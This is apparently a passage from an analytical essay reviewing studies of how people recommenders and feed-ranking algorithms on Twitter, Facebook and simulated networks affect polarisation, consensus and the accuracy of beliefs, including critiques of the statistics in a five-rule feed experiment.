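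Giving stronger agents the best-connected positions can help a group coordinate. In another task, each agent had to choose a colour that none of its neighbours had chosen, and two agents ran on a stronger model than the rest. In groups of 50, giving these two the best-connected positions led to 10.6 fewer clashes on average than giving them the least-connected ones.

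## Simulated societies in which a recommender chooses whom people hear

A people recommender, such as Twitter's "Who to Follow" box, gives each user different suggestions, whereas a popularity list shows everyone the same totals. Each accepted suggestion adds a source the user may hear from for years. In *WTF*, Twitter's own description of the service, Gupta, Goel and colleagues credit it with millions of new connections a day.

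Platform data show how such suggestions change a network. Their effect on beliefs is much harder to observe, so researchers simulate it. Most simulations measure polarisation instead of accuracy.

### How suggestions change a network

A common rule is to suggest friends of friends. If Ann follows Ben, and Ben follows Cal, the recommender suggests Cal to Ann. If she accepts, the three form a triangle, so clustering rises. A rule that suggests people with similar interests or opinions tends to raise homophily, and one that suggests the most-followed accounts raises centralisation.

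In practice the rules overlap, because a popular account is likely to be a friend of a friend. Ferrara, Espin-Noboa and colleagues (2022) compared several algorithms in *Link recommendations* and found that all of them tended to link friends of friends and all but one favoured accounts with many followers.

Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, explain how a friend-of-friend recommender makes popular accounts more popular. They model it as two random steps along the links, from a user to someone they follow and then to someone that person follows. In a random network, an account with 1% of all followers gets almost exactly 1% of the suggestions. Suggestions made in this proportion still speed up the growth of very popular accounts the most, because those accounts grow slowly without them. On Twitter, accounts with over a million followers were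 gaining about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both, the first group grows 50% faster and the second only 17% faster. Users also accepted suggestions of extremely popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010, which let Su and colleagues compare new links in the weeks before and after.

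| New links on Twitter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| Closing at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Triangles closed per link (median) | 5 | 7 |
| Eventually returned by the other user | 38% | 36% |

After Twitter released its recommender, accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster, compared with about 15% faster for accounts with under 10,000. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the recommender probably caused most of the change.

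The percentages in the table changed little, partly because people tend to connect with their contacts' contacts even without a recommender. In a field experiment, *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025) found that users were 35% more likely to follow an account back if they could see that they had a contact in common. Users can also override a recommender. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) varied the suggestions that new Twitter users received. The variation clearly changed the networks of users who followed all 20 suggestions, but made little difference for those who added some of their own choices and ended up following 30 accounts.

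A short trial can also be misleading about a recommender's long-term effects. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could make the number of links per person more equal at first but much less equal in the long run. Some effects lasted after the recommender was turned off, because the links it had created influenced which links people formed next.

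### Denser networks with fewer false claims

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested whether Twitter's suggestions lead people towards falsehood as well as into clusters. In autumn 2022 they created 20 automated accounts, each of which first followed one candidate for the US Senate. Half then followed everyone Twitter suggested, while the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. For comparison, the researchers also sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates.

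| First candidate followed, and how the network grew | Density | Contacts leaning to that candidate's side | Contacts' tweets about misleading election claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Twitter's suggestions | 19% | 20% | 0.21% |
| Republican, contacts' retweets | 13% | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican, real followers | – | 43% | 0.62% |
| Democrat, Twitter's suggestions | 18% | 41% | 0.08% |
| Democrat, contacts' retweets | 7% | 51% | 0.07% |
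| Democrat, real followers | – | 47% | 0.11% |

The suggestions produced denser but less politically uniform networks than retweets did. For the accounts that began with a Republican, they also cut the share of tweets about misleading claims by more than two-thirds. A dense network is therefore not necessarily partisan or misinformed.

The audit is small, and the automated accounts never posted or liked anything, so the recommender couldn't respond to their reactions as it would to a real user's. Duskin and colleagues also counted what contacts posted rather than what a user would read or believe. The lower exposure to misleading claims may just mean that the suggested accounts posted less about the election.

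### Adding recommended links to a simulated society

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) simulated 400 people connected by about 5,500 links. They varied how often links stayed within communities and how likely people were to hold their community's opinion rather than a random one.

In each step, everyone has two interactions. Usually they hear from someone they already follow, but sometimes the recommender suggests a new person. If they accept, they follow that person, drop an old contact at random and update their opinion. Dropping a contact represents limited attention and keeps the network's density constant. The recommender stops halfway through the run, after making as many suggestions as 40% of the number of links, but opinions continue to change.

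Cinus and colleagues tried four recommenders:

- The Jaccard index suggests people with overlapping connections.
- Personalized PageRank takes random walks that start from the user and often return there, then suggests the people it reaches most often.
- SALSA, which Twitter used, finds accounts close to the user and suggests others that many of them follow.
- An idealised recommender matches people by opinion alone.

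They combined each recommender with two models of opinion. In the bounded confidence model, opinions run from 0 to 1 and none is correct. People ignore any opinion at least 0.2 away from their own and otherwise move a fifth of the way towards it. Someone at 0.40 moves to 0.43 after hearing 0.55 but doesn't move after hearing 0.70. The second model is Bala and Goyal's model of clinicians choosing between two drugs, with 15 patients per batch and a success rate of 0.505 for the better drug.

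Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of those they follow. They measured polarisation by taking random walks along the links and checking how often the walks stayed on one side of the opinion scale. The table shows how Personalized PageRank changed each measure, compared with runs in which no links changed.

| Starting network | Echo chambers, drug model | Echo chambers, bounded confidence | Polarisation, drug model | Polarisation, bounded confidence |
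|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opinions, connected communities | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Mixed opinions, separate communities | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Shared opinions, connected communities | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Shared opinions, separate communities | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

All four recommenders strengthened echo chambers when members of each community shared opinions but the communities still had many links between them. When the communities were already separate, the recommenders could do little to separate them further, and Personalized PageRank and SALSA sometimes mixed them a little. These two recommenders generally increased polarisation, while the Jaccard index usually reduced it slightly.

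How people chose whom to unfollow had a much larger effect than whom the recommender told them to follow. In the third network in the table, when people tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most, the increase in echo chambers went from 0.02 to 0.42 in the drug model and from 0.08 to 0.76 under bounded confidence. Replacing even a small share of the suggestions with people of different opinions reversed the recommender's effect on both measures.

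The drug model has a true answer, but Cinus and colleagues don't report how many people found it, and their two measures can't replace that number. A population split evenly between the drugs is more polarised than one in which everyone has given up on the better drug, but more of its members are right.

The runs were probably too short to test accuracy well. In 100 steps, each clinician hears about 200 batches, or 3,000 patients. Someone who starts undecided and hears only from users of the better drug can expect 30 more successes than failures, enough to raise their credence from 0.50 to about 0.65. Random variation in that difference is larger than 30, so about 29% of such clinicians would still end up favouring the worse drug. The final opinions must therefore depend heavily on the starting ones.

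Many other opinion models can't measure accuracy. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) names a few that can, including the clinicians' model and an extended version of bounded confidence in which one opinion is the truth.

### When extra links can't increase conflict

The results depend on whether a new link replaces an old one. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, study recommenders that only add links. In their model, each person always keeps their initial opinion but expresses an average of it and the opinions their contacts express.

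Wang and Kleinberg define conflict as polarisation (the sum of squared distances from the average opinion) plus disagreement (the sum of squared differences between linked people), and prove that adding a link never increases conflict. Suppose Ann's initial opinion is 1, Ben's is −1, and neither is linked to anyone. Conflict is 2, all of it polarisation. If they become linked, they end up expressing 1/3 and −1/3. Polarisation falls to 2/9 and disagreement rises to 4/9, so conflict falls to 2/3.

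The model has no true answer, but we can add one. Because all links are mutual, the average expressed opinion always equals the average initial opinion, which is 0 for Ann and Ben. So a recommender can't change the collective error by adding links, but it can change the average individual error. If the truth is 1, the average individual error falls from 2 to 1.1 when Ann and Ben become friends. On a platform with one-way links, the average opinion could move towards the opinion of whoever has the most followers.

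Wang and Kleinberg also compared 13 recommendation algorithms on data from real networks. Some of the algorithms that better predicted which links people would form also reduced conflict more, but others did not.

### Bayesian agents and a single bot

People who update by Bayes' rule can also become polarised. Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated such people under three algorithm designs. Personalised recommendations increased polarisation by a small but significant amount. Giving users a preference for novelty didn't significantly reduce it, which suggests that encouraging people to look beyond their usual sources may not be enough. The study measured polarisation, so it doesn't show whether the users' beliefs became less accurate.

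Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, studied how a bot might influence people through what a recommender learns. They simulated 100 agents whose opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, started around 0.5. They compared runs with and without a bot whose opinion stayed at about 0.8.

At each step, the recommender shows each agent one opinion. It uses logistic regression on past reactions to predict how likely an agent is to engage with an opinion, based on its distance from the agent's own. Agents are more likely to engage with opinions that are similar to theirs or extreme, and they update their opinions only if they engage. If the bot often provokes reactions from agents who disagree with it, the recommender predicts that distance will reduce engagement less, and may then show everyone more distant opinions.

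The bot changed what the recommender learned. The coefficient for distance averaged −4.86 without the bot and −4.08 with it. Without the bot, the predicted odds of engagement at a distance of 0.3 were therefore 23% of the odds at zero distance, compared with 29% when the bot was present. The average opinion moved more than ten percentage points towards the bot's, and individual agents' opinions differed by 11 to 15 points between the two conditions.

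Pescetelli and colleagues emphasise that only about two agents engaged with the bot in each step, but over the 90 steps after the recommender's training period, that adds up to about 180 engagements, or nearly two per agent. Agents influenced by the bot could also pass its opinion on to others. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shift came through the recommender. One way to find out would be to let the recommender learn from reactions to the bot in both conditions but show the bot's posts in only one.

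Some populations converged on 0 and others on 1, so a ten-point shift in the average could mean that the bot moved every population slightly or that it reversed the outcome in about one run in ten.

The agents' version of Bayes' rule also makes repetition unusually powerful, because they treat every opinion they see as new evidence. They discount each opinion heavily, so an opinion of 0.8 counts as only 0.56. But an agent who starts at 0.5 and engages with the bot ten times ends up at 0.92, which is more extreme than the bot's own opinion of 0.8. Agents who remembered having already heard from the bot would move much less.

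### One message with two possible outcomes

A recommender can also push everyone towards the same opinion. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, add confirmation bias to the averaging rule. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the sender wants everyone to reach 1. A person with opinion x who receives a recommendation u moves to

a × (the weighted average of the opinions they hear) + (1 − a) × u × exp(−α(u − x)²)

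where a is the weight on other people and α is how sharply acceptance falls with distance. If α is 4, someone at 0.7 who receives a recommendation of 0.9 treats it as 0.77. Someone at 0 treats it as only 0.04.

When the sender gives everyone the same recommendation and α is 4, the number of possible consensuses depends on the recommended value. Below about 0.78, the group can only reach consensus at the recommended value. Above that threshold, three consensuses are possible, and two of them are stable, meaning the group returns to them after a small disturbance.

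For a recommendation of 0.9, the stable points are 0.9 and about 0.05, with a tipping point near 0.55. A group that agrees on 0.6 rises to 0.9, while one that agrees on 0.5 falls to about 0.05. Both groups would end at 0.5 under a milder recommendation of 0.5, so the stronger recommendation backfires in the second group.

This result depends on how the model treats rejection. A rejected recommendation counts as an opinion close to 0 and keeps its full weight in the formula, which pulls the second group down. If people ignored recommendations they found implausible, the group would stay near 0.5.

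The sender can avoid the problem by tailoring the recommendation to each person. Grünter and colleagues prove that the best recommendation for a person at x is x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2α)), up to a maximum of 1. For α = 4, this means recommending 0.35 to someone at 0 and 0.68 to someone at 0.5, then raising the recommendation as they move. People eventually reach 1 from any starting point. But 1 is only the sender's target, so the method would work equally well for spreading a false belief.

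### When separate clusters preserve the truth

In the drug model, clusters can help or harm clinicians, depending on who is in each cluster and whether the clusters later share results. Suppose 100 clinicians have starting credences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table applies the bound on early bad luck given above to three ways of grouping them. Everyone in a group sees all of that group's results.

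| Groups | Expected share who end up on the worse drug if the groups never share results |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | At most 1% |
| Ten groups of ten, formed at random | At most 11% |
| Ten groups of ten, sorted by starting credence | At least 50% |

Small groups are more easily misled, so permanent separation does harm even if people are grouped at random. But the chance that all ten random groups abandon the better drug is less than one in a billion. Separation therefore preserves useful diversity if the groups share results later, because those still using the better drug can correct the rest.

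Sorting by opinion is much worse, because the five most sceptical groups never try the better drug and so cannot discover their mistake. A friend-of-friend recommender could produce either kind of cluster. It sorts people by belief only if their existing links already do, which fits Cinus and colleagues' finding about the starting network.

Several models suggest that an engagement-driven platform would tend to group similar users together. *Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) models a platform that maximises engagement and finds that it relies too much on similarity between users, which locks them in echo chambers. Learning vanishes as the platform grows, perhaps because a larger platform can find closer matches for everyone. The paper proposes an algorithm that improves learning by also showing people opposing views.

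Clusters can also exchange results without new links between their members. Pandey and Sayama (2024), in *Effect of recommending users and opinions on the network connectivity*, found that recommending people generally left a simulated network fragmented, while recommending individual opinions from across the network kept it connected, whether those opinions were close to the users' own or far from them. However, recommending opinions also made the communities' ideas more similar, so a recommender that did this too early would remove the diversity that separation was meant to protect.

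Separation has no such benefit when people only have to pool their estimates. The bigger concern then is that friend-of-friend suggestions bring popular accounts extra followers, which could make influence more centralised.

Even for the clinicians, reconnecting the groups helps only if the sceptics believe the results they are shown, which the distrustful sceptics in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations do not. If a recommender keeps groups apart until their beliefs are firm, connecting them later may no longer change anyone's mind.

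## An experiment with five ways of ranking a feed

A platform can change what people hear by showing them different posts, without changing the links between them. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested how this affects real people's beliefs. Their experiment measured accuracy as well as polarisation, unlike most of the simulations of people recommenders. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) is a longer version with the same title. Its abstract repeats the main findings, and the 2024 version gives the detailed figures.

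### Votes on 72 posts

In the first wave, in spring 2023, 497 US residents voted on 72 short posts, paraphrased from real ones on X, Facebook, Reddit and the debating site Kialo. Each of six topics had six posts arguing for a claim and six arguing against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass, and had to use at least two upvotes and two downvotes per topic.

Three of the claims were forecasts that nobody could check yet:

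- The S&P 500 share index would close lower on 31 July 2023 than on 31 January. (It didn't.)
- July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. (It was.)
- Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% on 31 July. (It wasn't.)

The other three were matters of opinion: that social media platforms should never remove content, that all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and that religion has been good for humanity.

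People mostly voted for what they already believed. The chance of an upvote was 57% if a post agreed with the participant's view and 24% if it didn't. The chance of a downvote was 21% if the post agreed and 49% if it didn't. Posts that a Google classifier scored as more toxic attracted more votes overall, while confident wording made no detectable difference.

### The five rules

In the second wave, 995 new participants, half of them liberal and half conservative, stated their belief in each claim on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw three posts about it, voted on them and stated their belief again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five rules for choosing the posts, four of which used the votes from the first wave:

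- **Random:** three of the twelve posts, drawn separately for each participant.
- **Total engagement:** the three posts with the most votes from everyone, counting upvotes and downvotes alike.
- **Personalised engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- **Bridging-based:** the three posts with the most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes.
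- **Intelligence-based:** the three posts with the highest sum of upvotes from the other side and passes from the participant's own side.

The invented example below shows how differently the rules can rank the same four posts, given votes from 100 liberals and 100 conservatives.

| Post | Liberals: up / down / pass | Conservatives: up / down / pass | Rule that puts it first for a liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
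| A | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 70 / 20 | Personalised engagement |
| B | 10 / 85 / 5 | 60 / 30 / 10 | Total engagement |
| C | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 20 / 50 | Bridging-based |
| D | 20 / 20 / 60 | 55 / 15 / 30 | Intelligence-based |

The intelligence-based rule prioritizes arguments that one side values and the other neglects, because some of them may contain what Burton and colleagues call "inconvenient facts". It would put post A first for a conservative.

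The bridging-based rule ranks posts by how evenly their upvotes are split between liberals and conservatives, regardless of how many upvotes they get. A post with five upvotes from each side ranks above one with 100 from one side and 90 from the other. About 60% of participants in the first wave described themselves as liberal. If the rule used raw counts, a larger share of conservatives than of liberals had to upvote a post for the split to be even.

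None of the rules checks whether a post is true, so any gain in accuracy has to come from a link between how people vote and how good the arguments are.

### Groups that never met

For the opinion topics, Burton and colleagues measured the change in the variance of beliefs, with a drop meaning more consensus. For the forecasts, they measured the changes in collective error and average individual error, counting the truth as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

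Participants never saw each other's beliefs, so the experiment had no real groups to measure. Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 100 people from the roughly 199 in each condition and calculated the results as if each set were a group. They call these *statisticised groups*. To compare two rules, they used the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random group from one condition has a better result than a random group from the other. A value of 50% means neither rule has an advantage.

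Ordinary significance tests require independent observations, so they don't work on such groups, which are drawn repeatedly from the same participants. Any two groups from one condition share about 50 members. Drawing more groups would make the p-value arbitrarily small, even with no new participants.

The probability of superiority has a similar weakness because it depends on group size. I calculate roughly that a probability of 67% on one topic would have been about 60% with groups of 50 and 78% with groups of 150. With groups of 199, every group in a condition would be identical, so one rule would win every time.

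### What happened to accuracy and consensus

Burton and colleagues predicted that the bridging-based rule would increase consensus the most on the opinion topics and that the intelligence-based rule would improve accuracy the most on the forecasts. The table gives the probability of superiority, averaged across three topics.

| Compared with | Bridging-based rule: consensus | Intelligence-based rule: collective error | Intelligence-based rule: individual error |
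|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The intelligence-based rule beat three of the other four on accuracy but lost by a wide margin to total engagement. The bridging-based rule beat only personalised engagement on consensus. Showing three random posts produced more consensus than bridging did, and so did the intelligence-based rule, which wasn't designed to produce it.

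Burton and colleagues describe both predictions as partly supported, but that only required each prediction's rule to score above 51% against at least one of the other four. If the rules had made no difference, a given rule would still have beaten at least one other about 80% of the time.

If two rules had the same effect, chance alone would make every probability from 0% to 100% about equally likely on a single topic. This is because groups of 100 drawn from 199 people vary about as much as the results would if the researchers repeated the whole condition with 199 new people. Averaged over three unrelated topics, a result at least as far from 50% as 67% is would occur about a third of the time. The figure is about 7% for the 80% result and about 4% for the 17% result. With twelve comparisons in the table, one or two results like these are not very surprising.

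Burton and colleagues also report large effect sizes, but these compare group averages, which vary much less than individuals do. The 80% result corresponds to a difference of 1.2 standard deviations between groups of 100, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation between individuals.

### The feeds people liked

Participants rated the personalised engagement feeds as the most insightful, and gave them the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes. Yet Burton and colleagues found that these feeds led to the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs. They hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

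The finding on accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The intelligence-based rule beat random ranking by more than it beat personalised engagement on both measures of error, which would suggest that random ranking was the worst. The figures are averages over three topics, so personalised engagement could still have done worse than random ranking, for example by being much less accurate on one forecast. But the figures give no evidence of a large gap between the two.

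Participants found the posts chosen by total engagement the least civil and the most emotional, and less insightful than those chosen by the bridging-based and intelligence-based rules. But total engagement was the only rule that beat the intelligence-based rule on accuracy. A platform that surveyed its users about these feeds would therefore probably have dropped the most accurate one.

People may be poor judges of a feed partly because they can't see what it leaves out. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes an experiment in which an algorithm hid much of the relevant information from people doing an artificial learning task. Participants assumed that what they saw was representative, and they were more confident than their competence warranted.

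### Personalisation, approval or luck

Summaries of the experiment tend to blame engagement-based ranking in general. In the University of Copenhagen's press release about the 2026 version, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says the intelligence-based rule produced more accurate judgments than "both random and engagement-based ranking". This holds for personalised engagement but not for total engagement. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release also links high engagement to less accurate beliefs without separating the two rules, although it acknowledges that the results varied strongly by topic.

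Personalisation isn't necessarily the cause either, because the two engagement rules also differ in which votes they count. Total engagement includes downvotes, so it can promote a post that many people reject, whereas personalised engagement counts only upvotes. The poor results of personalised engagement could come from showing people their own side's favourites, from leaving out contested posts, or from both. Researchers could separate these effects by testing a rule that ranks posts by upvotes from everyone and another that ranks them by all votes from the participant's own side.

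Or the results could depend on the particular posts. Under total engagement, everyone saw the same three posts on each topic, so its results on the three forecasts depend on only nine posts. If a rule picked three of the twelve posts on a topic without regard to the truth, half the time at least two of them would argue for the right answer, and one time in eight this would happen on all three forecasts. Drawing more statisticised groups can't reduce this uncertainty, because the posts stay the same. A stronger test would use dozens of forecasts.

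The choice of posts seems to have mattered more than how widely the rule spread people's attention. The bridging-based rule centralised exposure as much as total engagement did, because it also showed everyone the same three posts. Yet the intelligence-based rule did better than one of these two rules and worse than the other. Random ranking spread attention evenly over all twelve posts and did poorly on accuracy.

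This doesn't mean centralised exposure is harmless. Participants read each feed once and never heard from each other, so no post could gain influence by passing from person to person, as an opinion does under the averaging rule. Votes on one feed also couldn't affect the next, the way downloads did in the Music Lab. The experiment isolates the immediate effect of three posts on one reader. Its main advantage over experiments on live platforms is that participants in one condition couldn't pick up content from another condition through their friends.

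### How closely the rules match real feeds

Burton and colleagues intended personalised engagement to mimic current platforms, but platforms count many reactions that don't signal approval. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X's "For You" feeds were more likely to show users posts that conflicted with their stated values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. Such a feed partly resembles ranking by total engagement, since an angry reply counts in a post's favour.

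The experiment's personalised rule also fits data from Twitter in early 2023 poorly. Participants in the experiment liked their personalised feeds best, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm. When the researchers ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, the feeds contained less anger and partisanship but may have strengthened echo chambers. The experiment's warning about personalised engagement may therefore apply more to feeds ranked by stated preferences than to the engagement-based feeds they were meant to replace.

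The good result for total engagement may not carry over to real platforms either. Participants chose among twelve posts that researchers had written, half on each side. On a real platform, anyone can compete for reactions with any claim. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* reports that people share links to high-quality news more often, but each link to low-quality news attracts more engagement. The pattern also appeared on Mastodon, a network that doesn't rank posts by engagement, so ranking algorithms can't be its only cause. A platform that rewards engagement would then add to the advantage low-quality news already has.

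### Why agreement is not accuracy

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who studies platform governance, proposed bridging-based ranking in 2022 to promote posts that people on different sides of a divide respond to positively. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn later named the kind of sorting the experiment used "diverse approval."

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, works on a similar principle. As Burton explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people by how they vote, then prioritizes statements that are new, that help distinguish the groups or that are likely to build consensus between them. Taiwan has used it to discuss how to regulate Uber.

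For a question like that, agreement is valuable in itself because people have to live under the same rule, but forecasts are different. Burton and colleagues give the example of a society that wants to know whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. Its members could all agree on the wrong answer, or they could disagree and still have an average belief close to the truth.

Burton proposed intelligence-based ranking for such questions in the same essay. Promoting accurate posts won't work if nobody knows the answer yet, and removing false ones has the same problem and also risks censorship. Promoting people with good track records is feasible on a forecasting site, but most social media users have no such record. Burton therefore suggested promoting posts according to how they are likely to change the group's beliefs. The rewiring rules for forecasters did this using each person's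 position in the distribution of forecasts. The rule in the feed experiment used votes instead, so the experiment tests only one version of the idea.

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a system on X that attaches corrections or context to posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Burton and colleagues call Community Notes a success for bridging and cite a 2022 paper on it by Wojcik and colleagues.

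In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating with a formula:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score reflects the remaining approval and determines whether the note appears.

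Suppose nine-tenths of the raters are on the left. One note pleases 90% of them and 10% of those on the right, while another pleases 70% of each side. A simple average would put the first note ahead, by 82% to 70%. Once the formula accounts for viewpoint, the second leads by roughly 70% to 50%.

This makes it hard for a majority to push through a partisan note. Agreement between the two sides is also some evidence that a note is accurate if they make different mistakes, because the note has survived objections from both. But the method can't detect a mistake that both sides share. It can also withhold a correct note if one side rejects it, as the distrustful clinicians rejected good data. Researchers have to compare the published notes with independent evidence to learn how accurate they are, and they also have to check the notes that never appeared.

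*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested alternative feed rankings on live platforms. The rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties but had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news.

### Adding random variety

Adding some posts at random is another way to widen what people see. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 163 people in the US. In each of five rounds, participants used a seven-point scale to rate a statement about spending money on climate change, and explained their rating. They then read three other people's responses, could change their rating, and chose three people to follow.

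In one condition, the recommender suggested people with similar ratings, and participants saw the responses of everyone they followed. In the other, it suggested people at random, and participants saw the responses of only one of the three people they followed, plus those of two random strangers. The random condition reduced homophily in the exposure network. The correlation between a participant's rating and the average rating they saw was 0.18, compared with 0.42 in the similar condition.

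The ranking method had much less effect on beliefs. Participants changed their rating 22.9% of the time in the similar condition and 27.4% in the random one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both conditions, those who changed tended to move towards the people they had just read.

People in the random condition followed others whose views were further from their own, with an average gap of 1.55 points compared with 1.20 in the similar condition. But the recommender had also offered them more distant people to choose from. Those they passed over were 2.10 points away on average, so they still preferred people closer to their own view. In the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, Adiba Mahbub Proma, the paper's first author, describes users as becoming "more open to differing views", but the larger gap may reflect whom they were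 offered more than any change in openness.

Willingness to change one's mind is also a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who abandons a correct belief after reading what three strangers wrote becomes less accurate. Proma and colleagues asked about policy preferences, which have no correct answer, so their experiment can't show whether a change of mind was helpful or harmful. Repeating it with forecasts like those in the five-ranking experiment could show this.

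## Switching a platform's algorithm on and off

Participants in the five-ranking experiment read a few posts in one sitting. On a real platform, people use a feed for years, and what it shows them affects whom they follow later. Several research teams have therefore changed the feeds of real users and surveyed them afterwards. The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and found almost no effect on attitudes. One possible reason, suggested by a later experiment on X, is that after an algorithm is switched off, users still follow the accounts it helped them find.

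### Three changes to Facebook feeds in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on a study of the 2020 US election. They recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of people's feeds, changed the feeds of a random group for about three months from late September, and published the first results in July 2023.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested removing every reshared post. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested pushing down all posts from friends, pages and groups whose politics seemed to match the user's. The table gives rounded participant numbers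 from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw | Effect on factual knowledge or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in political knowledge |
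| No reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | Lower news knowledge among participants |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share down from 54% to 36% | No measurable change in belief in false claims |

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, including ideological extremity and views of the candidates, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

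Their experiment comes closest to directly testing homophily in the exposure network. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the change, the average person saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28% of the feed, but posts from sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 26% to 36%. Participants also reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before, which partly offset the change.

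Political content made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. At that rate, only three or four of the 51 like-minded posts that each person lost per day would have been about politics.

### Fewer false stories, but less knowledge

The results on factual knowledge are the most relevant to accuracy. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the researchers expected both a chronological feed and the removal of reshares to reduce knowledge. The chronological feed increased the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but it did not significantly change election knowledge or news knowledge on Facebook or Instagram.

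Removing reshares lowered news knowledge by about 0.07 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th percentile. In Princeton SPIA's account, Andrew Guess explains that reshares spread some misinformation, but more come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The size of the changes fits this explanation. Without reshares, political news fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed, a drop of about 60%, while content from untrustworthy sources fell by only about a third.

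Guess and colleagues found this loss of knowledge in their sample but were less sure that it would hold for Facebook users in general. Participants did not become detectably worse at judging whether factual claims were accurate, so they seem to have missed some news without picking up more false beliefs.

Nyhan and colleagues' change could do little to reduce false beliefs, because people already saw few posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation. In the control group, these posts made up 0.76% of what people saw, or about two a day. Reducing exposure to like-minded sources lowered that to about 1.4 a day.

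Leaving Facebook may involve a similar trade-off. In another part of the project, researchers had some users deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks before the election. Deactivating Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggest that users who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation.

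So a feed with fewer untrustworthy posts doesn't necessarily produce better-informed users. It depends on what else disappears along with those posts.

### What the missing effects mean

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that social media causes harmful polarisation or meaningfully affects key political attitudes, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

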